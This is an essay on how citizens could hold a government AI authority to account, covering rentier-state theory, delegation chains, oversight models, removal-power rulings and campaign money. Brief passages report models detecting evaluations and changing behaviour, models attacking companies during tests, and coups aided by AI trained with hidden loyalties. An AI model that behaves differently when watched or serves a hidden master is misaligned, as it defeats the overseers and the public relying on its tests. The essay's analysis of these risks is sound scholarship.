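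Paler (2013), in *Keeping the Public Purse*, compared taxes with windfalls, which are revenue a government gets without taxing its own citizens. She worked with 1,863 people in Blora, a poor farming district on the Indonesian island of Java that expected large oil and gas revenues. According to her dissertation, *How Revenue and Information Shape Citizen Political Behavior* (2012), canvassers visited people at home and paid them for their time. One group received 14,000 rupiah, about $1.40, and had to give up 4,000 as a simulated tax to the district government. The other group received 10,000 and paid no tax, so both groups ended up with the same amount. Canvassers told this second group that most of the district's budget came from sources such as central government transfers and natural resources.

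The simulated tax raised the share of people willing to monitor the budget by 5 percentage points, and the share who used a postcard to tell the district government to do a better job by 6 percentage points. It did not increase political participation overall, perhaps because the benefit seemed too small to justify the effort.

Half the participants also learned how the district spent its money, including that only about 30 per cent went on programmes and services for citizens. This information raised by 44 percentage points the share who thought the government was doing worse than they had believed. Paler found that people in the windfall group reacted at least as strongly as those who had paid the tax. People apparently object when officials waste a budget even if they didn't pay for it, although they may be less likely to find out about the waste.

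A simulated tax of 40 US cents is a weak substitute for years of real taxation. Also, 93 per cent of participants came from households that had paid a real tax in the past year, so most of the windfall group came from taxpaying households too. Both facts may have reduced the measured effect. In a 2022 reanalysis of Paler's data and code, Loomas and colleagues reproduced seven of the eight claims they examined, according to FORRT, a project that catalogues replications.

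Both experiments concern the citizens' side of the bargain. They suggest that untaxed people lose some motivation to watch the government, and that good information can make up for at least part of that loss. But AI most directly threatens the ruler's need for people's money, a need that information cannot restore.

### What oil does to a government

A rentier state funds itself from sources such as oil, so it needs little tax from its citizens. It can use the money to keep the army and wealthy families loyal, and people who pay little tax may take less interest in politics. In a 2001 comparison of many countries, the political scientist Michael Ross found that oil wealth was associated with less democracy. His 2004 study found that taxes that were high relative to government spending were associated with moves towards democracy, which suggests that people respond to what they pay relative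 to what they get. A ruler might therefore also keep people quiet by giving them more for the same tax.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed the link between oil and dictatorship in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Oil-rich countries might have been different before anyone found oil, for example by having weaker institutions, so Haber and Menaldo compared each country with its own past over long periods. They found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they came to rely more on natural resources, and some of their tests suggested that countries became less so. Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied in 2014 that oil did hinder democracy, but only after the 1970s, when many governments took control of oil production from foreign companies and kept more of the profits. If they are right, the effect of AI wealth will also depend on how much of it governments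 collect.

Oil states also differ widely in how they treat their people. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which each earned slightly over $8,000 per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. A single autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, most people remained in abject poverty, and infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109.

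Eibl and Hertog think the threat of revolt explains much of the difference. Credible threats led rulers in Oman and most other Gulf monarchies to build welfare states. People who paid little tax could still frighten the government, which suggests that losing the leverage of withholding taxes is more dangerous when rulers also have less reason to fear an uprising.

### How AI could reduce the state's need for people

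Pay for labour has made up around 60 per cent of the American economy for over a century, according to Kulveit and colleagues. They expect this share to fall if AI takes over much of the work. More income would go to the owners of AI systems, and governments would collect more of their revenue from AI profits. A healthy and educated population would bring governments less revenue. This loss of revenue is the drop from 60 to 30 in the earlier example, and it could happen under a government that did not want to weaken its voters.

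Drago and Laine call the resulting loss of incentives to invest in people the "intelligence curse", after the "resource curse" that many economists see in countries rich in oil or minerals. They expect the intelligence curse to be stronger. An oil state still needs people to run its industry, bureaucracy and army, and it has a long-term reason to develop other industries because the oil will eventually run out. AI could replace those people too, and it won't run out as oil will.

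Drago and Laine would also take a rise in corporate taxes' share of government revenue, towards the share oil supplies in oil-rich states, as a sign that the curse is taking hold. In 2022 corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of revenue for the average government in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, while *The Intelligence Curse* puts oil's share at about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. But Norway is one of the best-governed countries in the world, so a high share would show that a government had become less dependent on its people without showing that it had begun to neglect them.

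A government's reliance on soldiers and police gives people a second kind of leverage. If it treats these forces or the communities they come from too badly, the forces may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Kulveit and colleagues think that AI surveillance and autonomous weapons could weaken this check. A state that can predict unrest and stop it early has less reason to make concessions to protesters.

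People are also partly protected because humans write, interpret and enforce the law, and can use their judgement in hard cases. If AI systems drafted statutes and helped decide cases, the law could become too complicated for most people to use without AI. If families challenged an AI authority's approval of a dangerous model, there might be no official who could explain the decision, and reviewing it might require another AI system. The authority would then struggle to meet Waldron's requirement that an agent explain its work in terms the principal can follow.

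Governments would have ordinary reasons to make these changes. AI could make administration cheaper and faster, and a country that refused to use it might fall behind its rivals. AI systems also won't build their own power bases, take bribes or defy orders out of conscience, if their designers can control them. Kulveit and colleagues accept that such a state might have less crime, less petty corruption and better public services. Citizens might welcome each step, even as they lost the ability to object to later ones.

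In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) describes a future in which human-level AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions, but treats it as a tail risk, an unlikely outcome with very large consequences.

### Soldiers and officials who can refuse

In the past, anyone who wanted to seize power illegally needed many helpers. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), argue that AI could replace those helpers. A head of state might staff the army and civil service with AI systems loyal to him personally. Someone at an AI company could secretly train a model to serve a particular person or group, even after the government had adopted it. A small group might keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan a coup, break into computer networks or design weapons.

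The more people an illegal plan needs, the more likely it is that someone will expose it. If it needs 500 people and each has a 1 per cent chance of exposing it, the chance that nobody does is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1 per cent. With 20 people, it is 82 per cent. This calculation assumes that people decide independently, but soldiers watch one another and often obey or refuse together. Even so, a leader who needs hundreds of helpers has to worry about what each of them will do.

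Replacing 480 of those people with copies of one AI model would not preserve 480 separate chances of exposure. The copies have the same training, so they would probably all respond to the same order in the same way, either helping or objecting.

Davidson and his co-authors want developers and governments to agree that AI systems must not help with coups, and they want independent experts to check models for hidden loyalties. A system that reliably refused illegal orders could be a better safeguard than a frightened conscript. It would also be less likely to obstruct lawful orders, which human officials sometimes do out of prejudice or self-interest.

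But somebody has to decide in advance what the system will refuse, and whoever controls its training could later change those rules. A national AI authority might write them, and its independence would then matter a great deal. In a government-led project, the leaders whom the rules are meant to restrain might also control the team that trains the system.

### How much leverage people might keep

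*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, accepts that states may lose their reason to serve most citizens but doubts that everyone would lose power. Even if AI systems produced nearly all income, it would by default go to their owners. If AI systems earned their own money, governments could tax it at more than 50 per cent. The people who run the leading states and companies would also have strong reasons to stay in control, and truthful AI advisers could warn them if they were losing it. The notes estimate that scenarios in which all humans lose power even though AI follows human intentions are about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI that does not follow those intentions.

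That disagreement matters for the future of humanity but makes less difference to public accountability. If a few thousand owners and officials keep their power while everyone else loses it, the public can no longer hold an AI authority to account.

Citizens might do better if most of them owned substantial capital. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that ownership alone would protect them, and cite Millidge's argument about the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs as the economy grew. Payments from the government carry a different risk, because a state that supplies most people's income gains leverage over them. The ruler in the earlier example, from whom workers could threaten to withhold 30, could now threaten to cut off their income. Shares that people own outright would give them more independence, as long as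 the state continued to respect their property.

People also don't need wages to vote. Retired people earn little from work, yet politicians in democracies compete hard for their support. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue but to matter less, because politicians will rely on AI advice about which laws to pass and even what existing law means. They also expect governments to lose less by rolling back civil liberties once they need citizens less. The example of retired voters is only partly reassuring, since they live in states that still depend on workers and soldiers. That dependence helps protect the vote itself, because a president who tries to stay in office after losing an election needs officials and soldiers to go along with it.

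Democracies have fared better with oil. A 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which Drago and Laine cite, found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway now has an oil fund worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine argue that few countries could follow Norway's example, because it had been a stable democracy since 1905 and already had an honest civil service, working courts and an active press.

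Norway is also a limited test of what AI might do. If oil supplies about 30 per cent of the state's revenue, most of the revenue still comes from other sources. The countries that stayed democratic after finding oil also still had human soldiers, police and judges. Their history gives good reason to think that an established democracy can survive when its government depends less on its people for money, but it cannot show what happens when the government also stops needing people to carry out its orders.

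A more basic objection is that dependence never protected people as well as the theory suggests. States and landowners relied heavily on slaves, serfs and conscripts without giving them a say, and needing people's labour can be a reason to stop them from leaving. Weigel notes that Deborah Boucoyannis has also challenged accounts of early taxation as a bargain, and stresses how much of it was coercion. Kulveit and colleagues say that even the worst regimes needed people, and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs, but they don't claim that governments have ever fully served their people. On that reading, dependence set a minimum standard of treatment that was often very low, and parliaments, courts and political movements did much to raise it.

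*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also argues that society can deal with these problems as they appear, because a gradual loss leaves more time to respond than a coup does. AI could help, for instance by giving every citizen a system that represents their political interests. Kulveit and colleagues propose something similar, but they are less confident about waiting, since losses of economic, cultural and political influence can reinforce one another.

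The tax bargain gives another reason to act early. As wages fall from 60 towards 30 in the example, workers can win their council only while wages supply more than 40. Below that level the ruler will refuse, and he may abolish a council he has already granted unless something else deters him. If workers wait until they are sure they are losing influence, they may have too little left to bargain with.

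## The chain of delegation from voters to an AI authority

Few citizens will deal with an AI authority directly. They elect politicians, who pass the law that creates the authority and choose its head, and the head hires the people who test the models. The political scientist Kaare Strøm described representative government as a chain of this kind in *Delegation and Accountability in Parliamentary Democracies* (2000). Voters delegate to legislators, legislators to a head of government, the head of government to ministers, and ministers to civil servants. Accountability should run back along the chain, with each agent answering to whoever gave it the task.

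In Strøm's ideal parliamentary system, each agent answers to one principal. An American agency head has several, because the president, Congress and the courts all have some power over her. She faces more questions as a result, but she can also tell the president that Congress constrained her, or vice versa.

### What each principal can see and do

| Principal and agent | What the principal can see | What the principal can do |
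|---|---|---|
| Voters and elected politicians | News reports, campaign claims, harm that has already happened | Vote them out at the next election |
| Legislature and executive | Testimony, official reports, audits | Change the law, cut budgets, reject nominees |
| President or minister and head of the authority | Briefings, and any file they think to ask for | Dismiss her or change her instructions, where the law allows |
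| Head of the authority and technical staff | Test reports, which she may lack the time or skill to check | Overrule, reassign or discipline them |
| Technical staff and contractors | The finished test and its scores | Reject the work or end the contract |

The people at the top of the table have the final say over the authority but know less about the model than those at the bottom. Suppose in the hospital case an evaluator described the danger in a forty-page report, the head of the authority read a two-page summary, and the president heard one sentence about it in a briefing. The warning could be lost on the way up even if no one lied.

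The chain of delegation includes private contractors that voters rarely hear about. In October 2026 the company Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that it developed with the US government's AI testing centre. The questions concern knowledge that could serve good or bad purposes, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Scale tested about 30 frontier models and found that they usually answered even when they identified a question as open to misuse. The company keeps the questions private, because a model that has already seen them may get an inflated score. That is good practice, but a legislator who wants to know whether the test measures danger has to trust Scale or the officials who worked with it.

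Strøm lists four precautions a principal can take. Before handing over a task, it can write precise terms and screen the candidates. Afterwards, it can demand reports and let other bodies check the agent. He thought parliamentary systems depend heavily on screening, which political parties do over a minister's career, and are weaker at checking afterwards. Screening alone would be a poor safeguard for an AI authority. Few people can judge a frontier model, and many of those who can have worked for the companies that build such models. Even a well-chosen head will have to assess models that did not exist when she took office.

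### Inspection and complaint

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), by Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz, describes two ways legislators can oversee an agency. In "police patrol" oversight, they inspect a sample of the agency's work on their own initiative, by holding hearings, reading reports or sending auditors. In "fire alarm" oversight, they give citizens and interest groups the means to spot a bad decision and complain about it, and step in only when someone does.

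Other scholars had seen little routine inspection by Congress and accused it of neglecting oversight. McCubbins and Schwartz replied that members had good reasons to prefer responding to complaints. Inspection takes up members' time with decisions no voter objects to, and it can still miss the ones voters do object to. People who complain do most of the searching themselves, and the legislator who helps them gets the credit.

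Complaints work best when victims know what happened to them and who did it. On 2 December 2026 the EU began to apply a ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that individuals can complain to the authorities or go to court, and that a complaint tool covers systems supervised by the EU's AI Office. A woman who finds a fake nude picture of herself has good reason to use the tool. But it takes complaints about AI systems, so if she thinks the Office ignored her, she has to complain elsewhere, such as to the EU's ombudsman.

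The families in the hospital case don't know that evaluators saw the danger beforehand, so they have no particular decision to complain about. A developer waiting for a licence knows how long the authority has taken and will complain if the delay is costly. Legislators who rely on complaints will therefore hear far more about an authority that is too strict than about one that is too lenient.

Inspectors with access to secret files also need to understand them. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes a "capability-accountability trap". Governments need experts to deal with complicated technology, but expertise makes their decisions hard for courts, legislators and the public to follow. Justice John Paul Stevens admitted to this difficulty when the US Supreme Court was considering a technical dispute over air pollution: "When I get so confused, I go with the agency."

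American judges have mostly coped by checking procedure. They ask whether the agency kept a record and gave reasons, which they can do without deciding whether the science is right. The procedure has become a burden. Caputo cites a recent revision of the limit on fine particles in the air, in which officials took three years to change one number, processed 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page preamble.

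Secrecy weakens inspection further. Committee members who read a classified file usually can't show it to an outside expert or tell voters what they found. If the members should act on what they found but don't, voters have no way of knowing.

Disclosure would solve some of these problems. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) gives the example of COMPAS, a program that some American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Its method is a trade secret, but anyone with statistical training could assess it if the owner revealed it. Recent frontier models are harder to assess because they can detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour, so an inspector with every file might still not know how a model will behave in use.

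The US Food and Drug Administration shows that oversight can work even when the evidence is technical. By early 2025 it had authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI. It publishes summaries of its decisions, keeps a database of adverse events and can recall a product, and Rost rates its accountability as strong. But most of these devices are narrow systems that its reviewers can still assess. Rost's ratings are also only one person's judgement of six cases. The most capable models in the sample fall under some of the weakest institutions, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difficulty comes from the technology.

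### The cost of missing an abuse

The earlier model of the vote as a sanction assumed that voters always notice when an official takes too much. Suppose they notice only with probability *p*. An official who grabs *R* then loses office if they notice, and otherwise stays and grabs it again next term. The value *V* of behaving this way is what he gets now plus the same prospect next term if he survives:

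*V* = *W* + *R* + *d*(1 − *p*)*V*, so *V* = (*W* + *R*)/(1 − *d*(1 − *p*)).

Staying within the voters' limit is still worth (*W* + *r*)/(1 − *d*). He will do so only if this is at least as much as *V*, which gives

*r* ≥ (1 − *d*)(*W* + *R*)/(1 − *d*(1 − *p*)) − *W*.

With *R* = 100, *W* = 10 and *d* = 0.8, as before, the results are as follows.

| Chance that voters notice the abuse | Rent that they must tolerate |
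|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 12 |
| 75 per cent | 17.5 |
| 50 per cent | about 27 |
| 25 per cent | 45 |
| 10 per cent | about 69 |

The damage grows faster as voters notice less. The tolerable rent rises by 5.5 when *p* falls from 100 to 75 per cent, and by about 18 when *p* falls from 50 to 25 per cent.

Inspection and complaint both raise *p*. If each catches an abuse 30 per cent of the time, and they work independently, *p* is 51 per cent and voters must tolerate a rent of about 26. If the authority then classifies its test results and the complaints stop, *p* drops to 30 per cent and the rent rises to 40. Voters could make up for poor information by paying the official more, but this is expensive. When they notice half of all abuses, they would have to raise the salary from 10 to 32 to bring the tolerable rent back to 12.

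These figures assume that voters never punish an honest official by mistake. With evidence this technical, they sometimes would, which would raise the figures. The model also leaves out abuses discovered years later. Including them would lower the figures, because the prospect of late discovery deters an official who still expects to have something to lose by then.

### The dilemma of independence

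The same arithmetic applies to the head of an AI authority who serves at the president's pleasure, as long as the president objects to the abuse. But if he wants a favoured developer's model approved, he can dismiss her for refusing. Legislatures have often tried to prevent this by giving agency leaders fixed terms and letting the president remove them only "for cause", such as neglect of duty.

This protection would help an honest head stand up to a president who wants a dangerous model kept in service until after the election. It would also help a careless head keep her job after patients have died, and voters could no longer hold her to account by pressuring the president. Matthew Stephenson, a legal scholar whom Caputo cites, summarises the conventional view that insulation can improve expert decisions but makes an agency less responsive to political majorities.

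A for-cause rule is meant to let the president punish the head of the authority for neglect but not for disagreement. Someone still has to decide which of the two occurred. In the hospital case, the president could call the approval neglect, while the head of the authority could call it an honest mistake.

### Trump v. Slaughter and Trump v. Cook

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer protection law. By statute, he could remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In his letter, he instead wrote that her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026).

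On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the president and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 case that had upheld such restrictions. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to a single president, so officials who exercise part of that power must answer to him and he must be able to remove them at will. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court held that an agency uses executive power when it makes binding rules for private parties, judges cases itself or sues in federal court.

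Justice Sotomayor replied for the three dissenters that the Constitution has no provision on removing such officials, that people in the founding period disagreed about removal, and that Congress had been creating independent commissions since 1887. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that she also warned the ruling would disrupt agencies that Congress designed to rely on nonpartisan expertise.

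In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, five justices allowed Lisa Cook to remain a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, while she challenged her dismissal. Trump had accused her of committing mortgage fraud before she took office. The Court held that Congress may protect the Reserve's governors from removal without cause, and that the president must give them notice and a chance to respond before removing them. It relied on the example of the First and Second Banks of the United States, early national banks that operated outside the president's control.

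The dissenters in *Slaughter* asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should escape the rule. Some dissenters in *Cook* had the opposite concern. Justice Thomas would have struck down the Federal Reserve's protection as well, and Justice Barrett saw a "serious tension" between the rulings, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026).

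An American AI commission that could license developers and switch off their systems would exercise executive power under almost any reading of *Slaughter*, and there is no obvious founding-era precedent to justify an exception. Congress therefore probably could not protect the commission's leaders from dismissal, but it could still use Senate confirmation, quorums and voting rules to limit what the president's appointees can do alone.

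The Court left some questions open. Gibson Dunn notes that the ruling may not cover work that officials have traditionally done outside the executive branch, such as in legislative agencies. Congress might try to put model testing in such an agency, which would report its findings to legislators and leave licensing to the president's appointees. The law firm Paul, Weiss points out that the Court also did not address lower-ranking officers or civil service protections. This second question affects the evaluator in the hospital case, who may write a less candid report if the president can dismiss her for it.

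Justice Gorsuch, who joined the majority, suggested that Congress might never have given agencies such broad powers if it had known that the president would control them. He expects presidents to veto any attempt to take those powers back. Any future AI law could likewise be hard to reverse. If Congress creates a strong AI authority and later regrets it, it may need a two-thirds majority in both houses to weaken the authority.

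*Slaughter* makes responsibility clearer, because a president can no longer say he could not dismiss the person who made a bad decision. Caputo thinks the Court was right that complexity has eroded accountability but wrong to respond by weakening expert agencies. Voters still depend on experts to find out whether an approval was a mistake. Caputo hopes AI tools will help courts and legislators examine long technical records at much lower cost. Such tools could not help a committee examine records that the authority refuses to release.

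### Three existing bodies

No body in the United States yet has the powers of a central AI authority. On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with three other officials, including the chairman of the FTC. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton is a former Wall Street lawyer with no background in the technology industry, as ETV Bharat's *Trump Confirms National Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton As New AI Czar* (2026) notes.

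Trump did not say what powers the Force would have. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the Force's reported charter gives it 120 days to write a report on AI risks and related questions. The charter also proposes that the Force consider whether AI laboratories should have a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that Congress had not authorised the Force. The lack of authorisation also affects the Force's accountability. The president can question and dismiss its members, but a congressional committee has no agreed standard for judging its work because Congress has not given it a task in law.

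The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small centre in the Commerce Department, does the government's technical testing. Until recently it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (November 2026). One director lost the job within days of starting in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The head of the parent institute now fills in. The centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August Congress began asking why.

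Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said that the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money, but an informal arrangement is hard for Congress to oversee. If someone in the White House softens a finding before Congress sees it, legislators may never learn that an earlier version existed. The White House finalised its voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September. Without the framework, outsiders cannot check whether the government's tests follow its own rules.

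The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, is much closer to a central authority. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models and restrict their access to the European market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

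The Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright and training data, and a separate set of requests covered safety and security. If the answers are inadequate, the Office can evaluate a model itself. The Commission did not name the companies at first, but in October cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reported that the Commission wanted information from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had attacked other companies during tests.

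The Office can make developers explain themselves, but European voters control it only indirectly. They elect the European Parliament, which approves a Commission that national governments have largely nominated. The Parliament can force the whole Commission to resign by a two-thirds vote, but it cannot dismiss the officials who run the AI Office. It is unlikely to bring down the Commission over one badly handled model, so it relies on hearings, questions and its share of control over the budget. Companies can challenge a fine in court, but a citizen who thinks the Office should have imposed one would find it much harder to get a hearing there.

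### An agency run by states

An international AI agency would lengthen the chain further. The political theorist Robert Dahl doubted that any international organisation could be democratic. In *Can International Organizations Be Democratic?* (1999), he argued that citizens have weak control over foreign policy even in established democracies, and he expected them to have still less over an international body, where government leaders and officials bargain on behalf of peoples who have little sense of a common identity. Dahl accepted that a country might gain enough from such a body to justify joining it, but he wanted the loss of democratic control weighed against that gain.

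The detection model gives a rough idea of how much a longer chain of delegation weakens accountability. Suppose voters notice half of the abuses at a national authority. At an international one, their government's delegate must also learn of the abuse, and the government must then make it public. If each extra step succeeds 80 per cent of the time, voters notice 32 per cent of abuses, and the rent they must tolerate rises from about 27 to about 38.

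Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane were more hopeful in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (2005). They agreed that there is no global public that could hold world leaders to account through elections, but they listed seven other mechanisms that can restrain abuses of power. An AI agency run by states could be subject to all seven, though not equally.

| Mechanism | How it might work for an international AI agency |
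|---|---|
| Hierarchical | The director disciplines or dismisses inspectors |
| Supervisory | A council of member governments questions the director |
| Fiscal | Governments withhold their contributions |
| Legal | A tribunal reviews decisions, if the treaty creates one |
| Market | Investors avoid firms or countries that rely on certificates they don't trust |
| Peer | National testing institutes repeat the agency's tests |
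| Reputational | Journalists and campaigners publicise its failures |

Governments control most of the stronger accountability mechanisms. Grant and Keohane distinguish between accountability to those who entrust an organisation with power and accountability to those whom its decisions affect. Member states would have the first kind through the council and the budget. The families in the hospital case would need the second kind, and would depend mainly on publicity and any tribunal that would hear them.

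Peer review depends on access to the models, which a powerful state can restrict. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute until US authorities had tested them (ITPro, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). The institute's director also told the chair of a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had received Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 when it came out. The restriction was not total, since British testers had examined OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

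A treaty could give an international agency its own right to inspect models, but the states where the developers are based would have to agree to it, and they could later threaten to withdraw. A country with no frontier developer would have a vote on the council but no models and probably little money to withhold.

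## How money becomes political influence

The chain of delegation from voters to an AI authority begins with an election campaign, which needs funding. Public Citizen, in *Corporations Pour Record-Smashing $737 Million Into 2026 Midterms* (2026), counted $737 million in company contributions to political committees for the US elections of November 2026. Crypto, online betting and Big Tech interests, including AI companies, gave $391 million of the total, according to Common Dreams' *Before Citizens United, Corporations Spent $12.8 Million on 2010 Elections* (2026). Public Citizen campaigns for tighter limits on such money, but its count comes from public filings. The count omits lobbying and money from nonprofits that hide their donors, as HR NEWS notes in *$737 Million* (2026), and it includes some investment vehicles of rich individuals.

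The money went to super PACs and similar committees. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates, so the owners of an AI company can spend as much as they like to help or defeat the legislators who will write the law on AI. They cannot lawfully pay a legislator for her vote, so the money has to influence her in some other way.

### The price of a rule

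The simplest account treats influence as a trade. Grossman and Helpman (1992), in *Protection For Sale*, wrote about import tariffs, but their reasoning applies to any rule that enriches an industry at the public's expense. Their politicians care about the contributions they collect and about the welfare of voters. The government picks the policy that gives the highest value of

*aW* + *C*,

where *W* is public welfare in money terms, *C* is contributions, and *a* is the weight that the government puts on a dollar of welfare compared with a dollar of contributions.

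Suppose the AI industry wants a rule that shortens safety testing. The rule would bring the industry $2 billion and cost everyone else $5 billion, so welfare would fall by $3 billion. If the government requires *a* dollars in contributions for each dollar of lost welfare, it will pass the rule only if the industry contributes at least $3*a* billion. The industry will pay no more than the $2 billion it would gain, so a deal is possible if 3*a* ≤ 2, or when *a* is at most two thirds.

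| Weight on welfare (*a*) | Smallest contribution the government would accept | Does the rule pass? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $30 million | Yes |
| 0.1 | $300 million | Yes |
| 0.5 | $1.5 billion | Yes |
| 1 | $3 billion | No |

The industry pays so little in the top rows because nobody is spending money to oppose it. If the people who would lose $5 billion had a lobby, they could outspend the industry and still save money. But the loss is only $50 for each of 100 million households, and few people will organise over that amount.

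Economists who fitted the model to American trade barriers from 1983 found roughly the pattern it predicts, but the government seemed to give public welfare many times more weight than contributions. If that weight, *a*, were 5, an industry with $2 billion to gain could buy a rule only if the net loss to the public was $400 million or less. The model does not easily explain other facts, such as industries that won protection without an organised lobby. In *Selling 'Protection For Sale'*, Ethier considered the relevance of the wider theory of trade policy behind the model still an open question.

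Campaign contributions in the United States are puzzlingly small. National campaigns cost about $3 billion in 2000, when the federal government was spending nearly $2 trillion a year. If contributions bought policy at good prices, companies should have been giving far more. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?*, a 2003 article by Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder, reviewed about forty studies of contributions and votes in Congress. In roughly three out of four tests, the money had no clear effect or appeared to move votes away from what donors wanted. The article concluded that most donors give because they want to take part, as people do when they join a campaign or support a charity.

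In *Quid Pro Quo?* (2020), Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Jörg Spenkuch used share prices to test whether companies benefit from campaign contributions. If contributions buy favours, investors should value a company slightly more when a candidate its political committee backed narrowly wins than when one narrowly loses. The study found no such gain on average, which is good evidence that ordinary corporate contributions don't routinely buy large favours.

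It is weaker evidence about AI companies. A corporate committee may legally give a candidate at most $5,000 per election, whereas super PACs have no cap. An average over many companies could also hide a few valuable favours. And share prices would not react to the election result if both candidates had already agreed to what the company wanted.

### Meetings and borrowed labour

Money may give donors access to officials even when it does not change how those officials vote. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman tested this with a liberal advocacy group, which asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its local members, all of them campaign donors, about a bill. The group told some offices, chosen at random, that the visitors were local donors, and told the rest only that they were constituents. Kalla and Broockman reported in 2016 that senior officials made themselves available three to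 four times as often when they knew they would be meeting donors.

Offices were randomly assigned to hear about the donations, so the difference almost certainly came from the word "donor". Kalla and Broockman did not show that the meetings changed any votes. Even so, the committee chair in the hospital case has limited time, and both the developer's investors and the families want an hour of it. If the investors get that hour, she hears their argument for keeping the authority's file closed and may never hear the best argument for opening it.

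Lobbyists often already agree with the legislators they meet, which seems odd if the purpose of lobbying is to persuade. Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff's *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006) explains this by treating lobbying as free labour. Legislators don't have time to pursue all their goals, so lobbyists choose legislators who share their aims and supply them with research, draft text and news of how colleagues will vote.

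Suppose a member of Congress wants two AI bills equally, one to speed up approvals and one to give victims access to the authority's files. Each would take her staff 200 hours. Industry lobbyists offer to do 150 hours of the work on the first bill, and nobody offers to help with the second. She finishes the first and runs out of time for the second, although no one has changed her mind. A study of votes and contributions would miss this influence, because the second bill never came to a vote.

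Such help can improve the law. Legislators with few technical staff need someone to tell them which rules could work, and the company that built a model often knows the most about it. Anthropic's draft bill of October 2026 is an example. But the supply of such help depends on who can pay for it.

### Choosing candidates and frightening the rest

A donor who helps a like-minded candidate win does not need to influence her later. Helping a candidate win is cheapest in a primary, the election in which American parties choose their candidates, because fewer people vote and many of them have never heard of the people running. In a district that one party always wins, that party's primary also decides who goes to Congress.

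Leading the Future, the larger of the super PAC networks that want lighter regulation of AI, worked mainly in primaries. It thought its money did more there to make candidates known and to shape their approach to AI, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. In one round of spending, it promised $1.5 million to three Republicans running for seats described as reliably Republican in Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*.

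Al Olszewski lost a Republican primary in Montana by 30 points after a super PAC backed by OpenAI's co-founder spent $877,000 on ads for his opponent (Los Angeles Times, *'I got crushed'*, 2026). The ads alone seem unlikely to account for a gap that wide.

Money can also influence legislators without being spent. *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (Marcos Chamon and Ethan Kaplan, 2013) describes how a group can do this by threatening to fund an opponent. Suppose a group tells a legislator that it will spend $100,000 on her behalf if she supports its bill and $1 million on her opponent if she refuses. If she supports the bill, the filings show only $100,000, but her choice changed the difference in spending between her and her opponent by $1.1 million. Such threats would help explain why small contributions seem to have a large effect on policy. They would also explain why share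 prices barely react to close elections, since a group can threaten both candidates.

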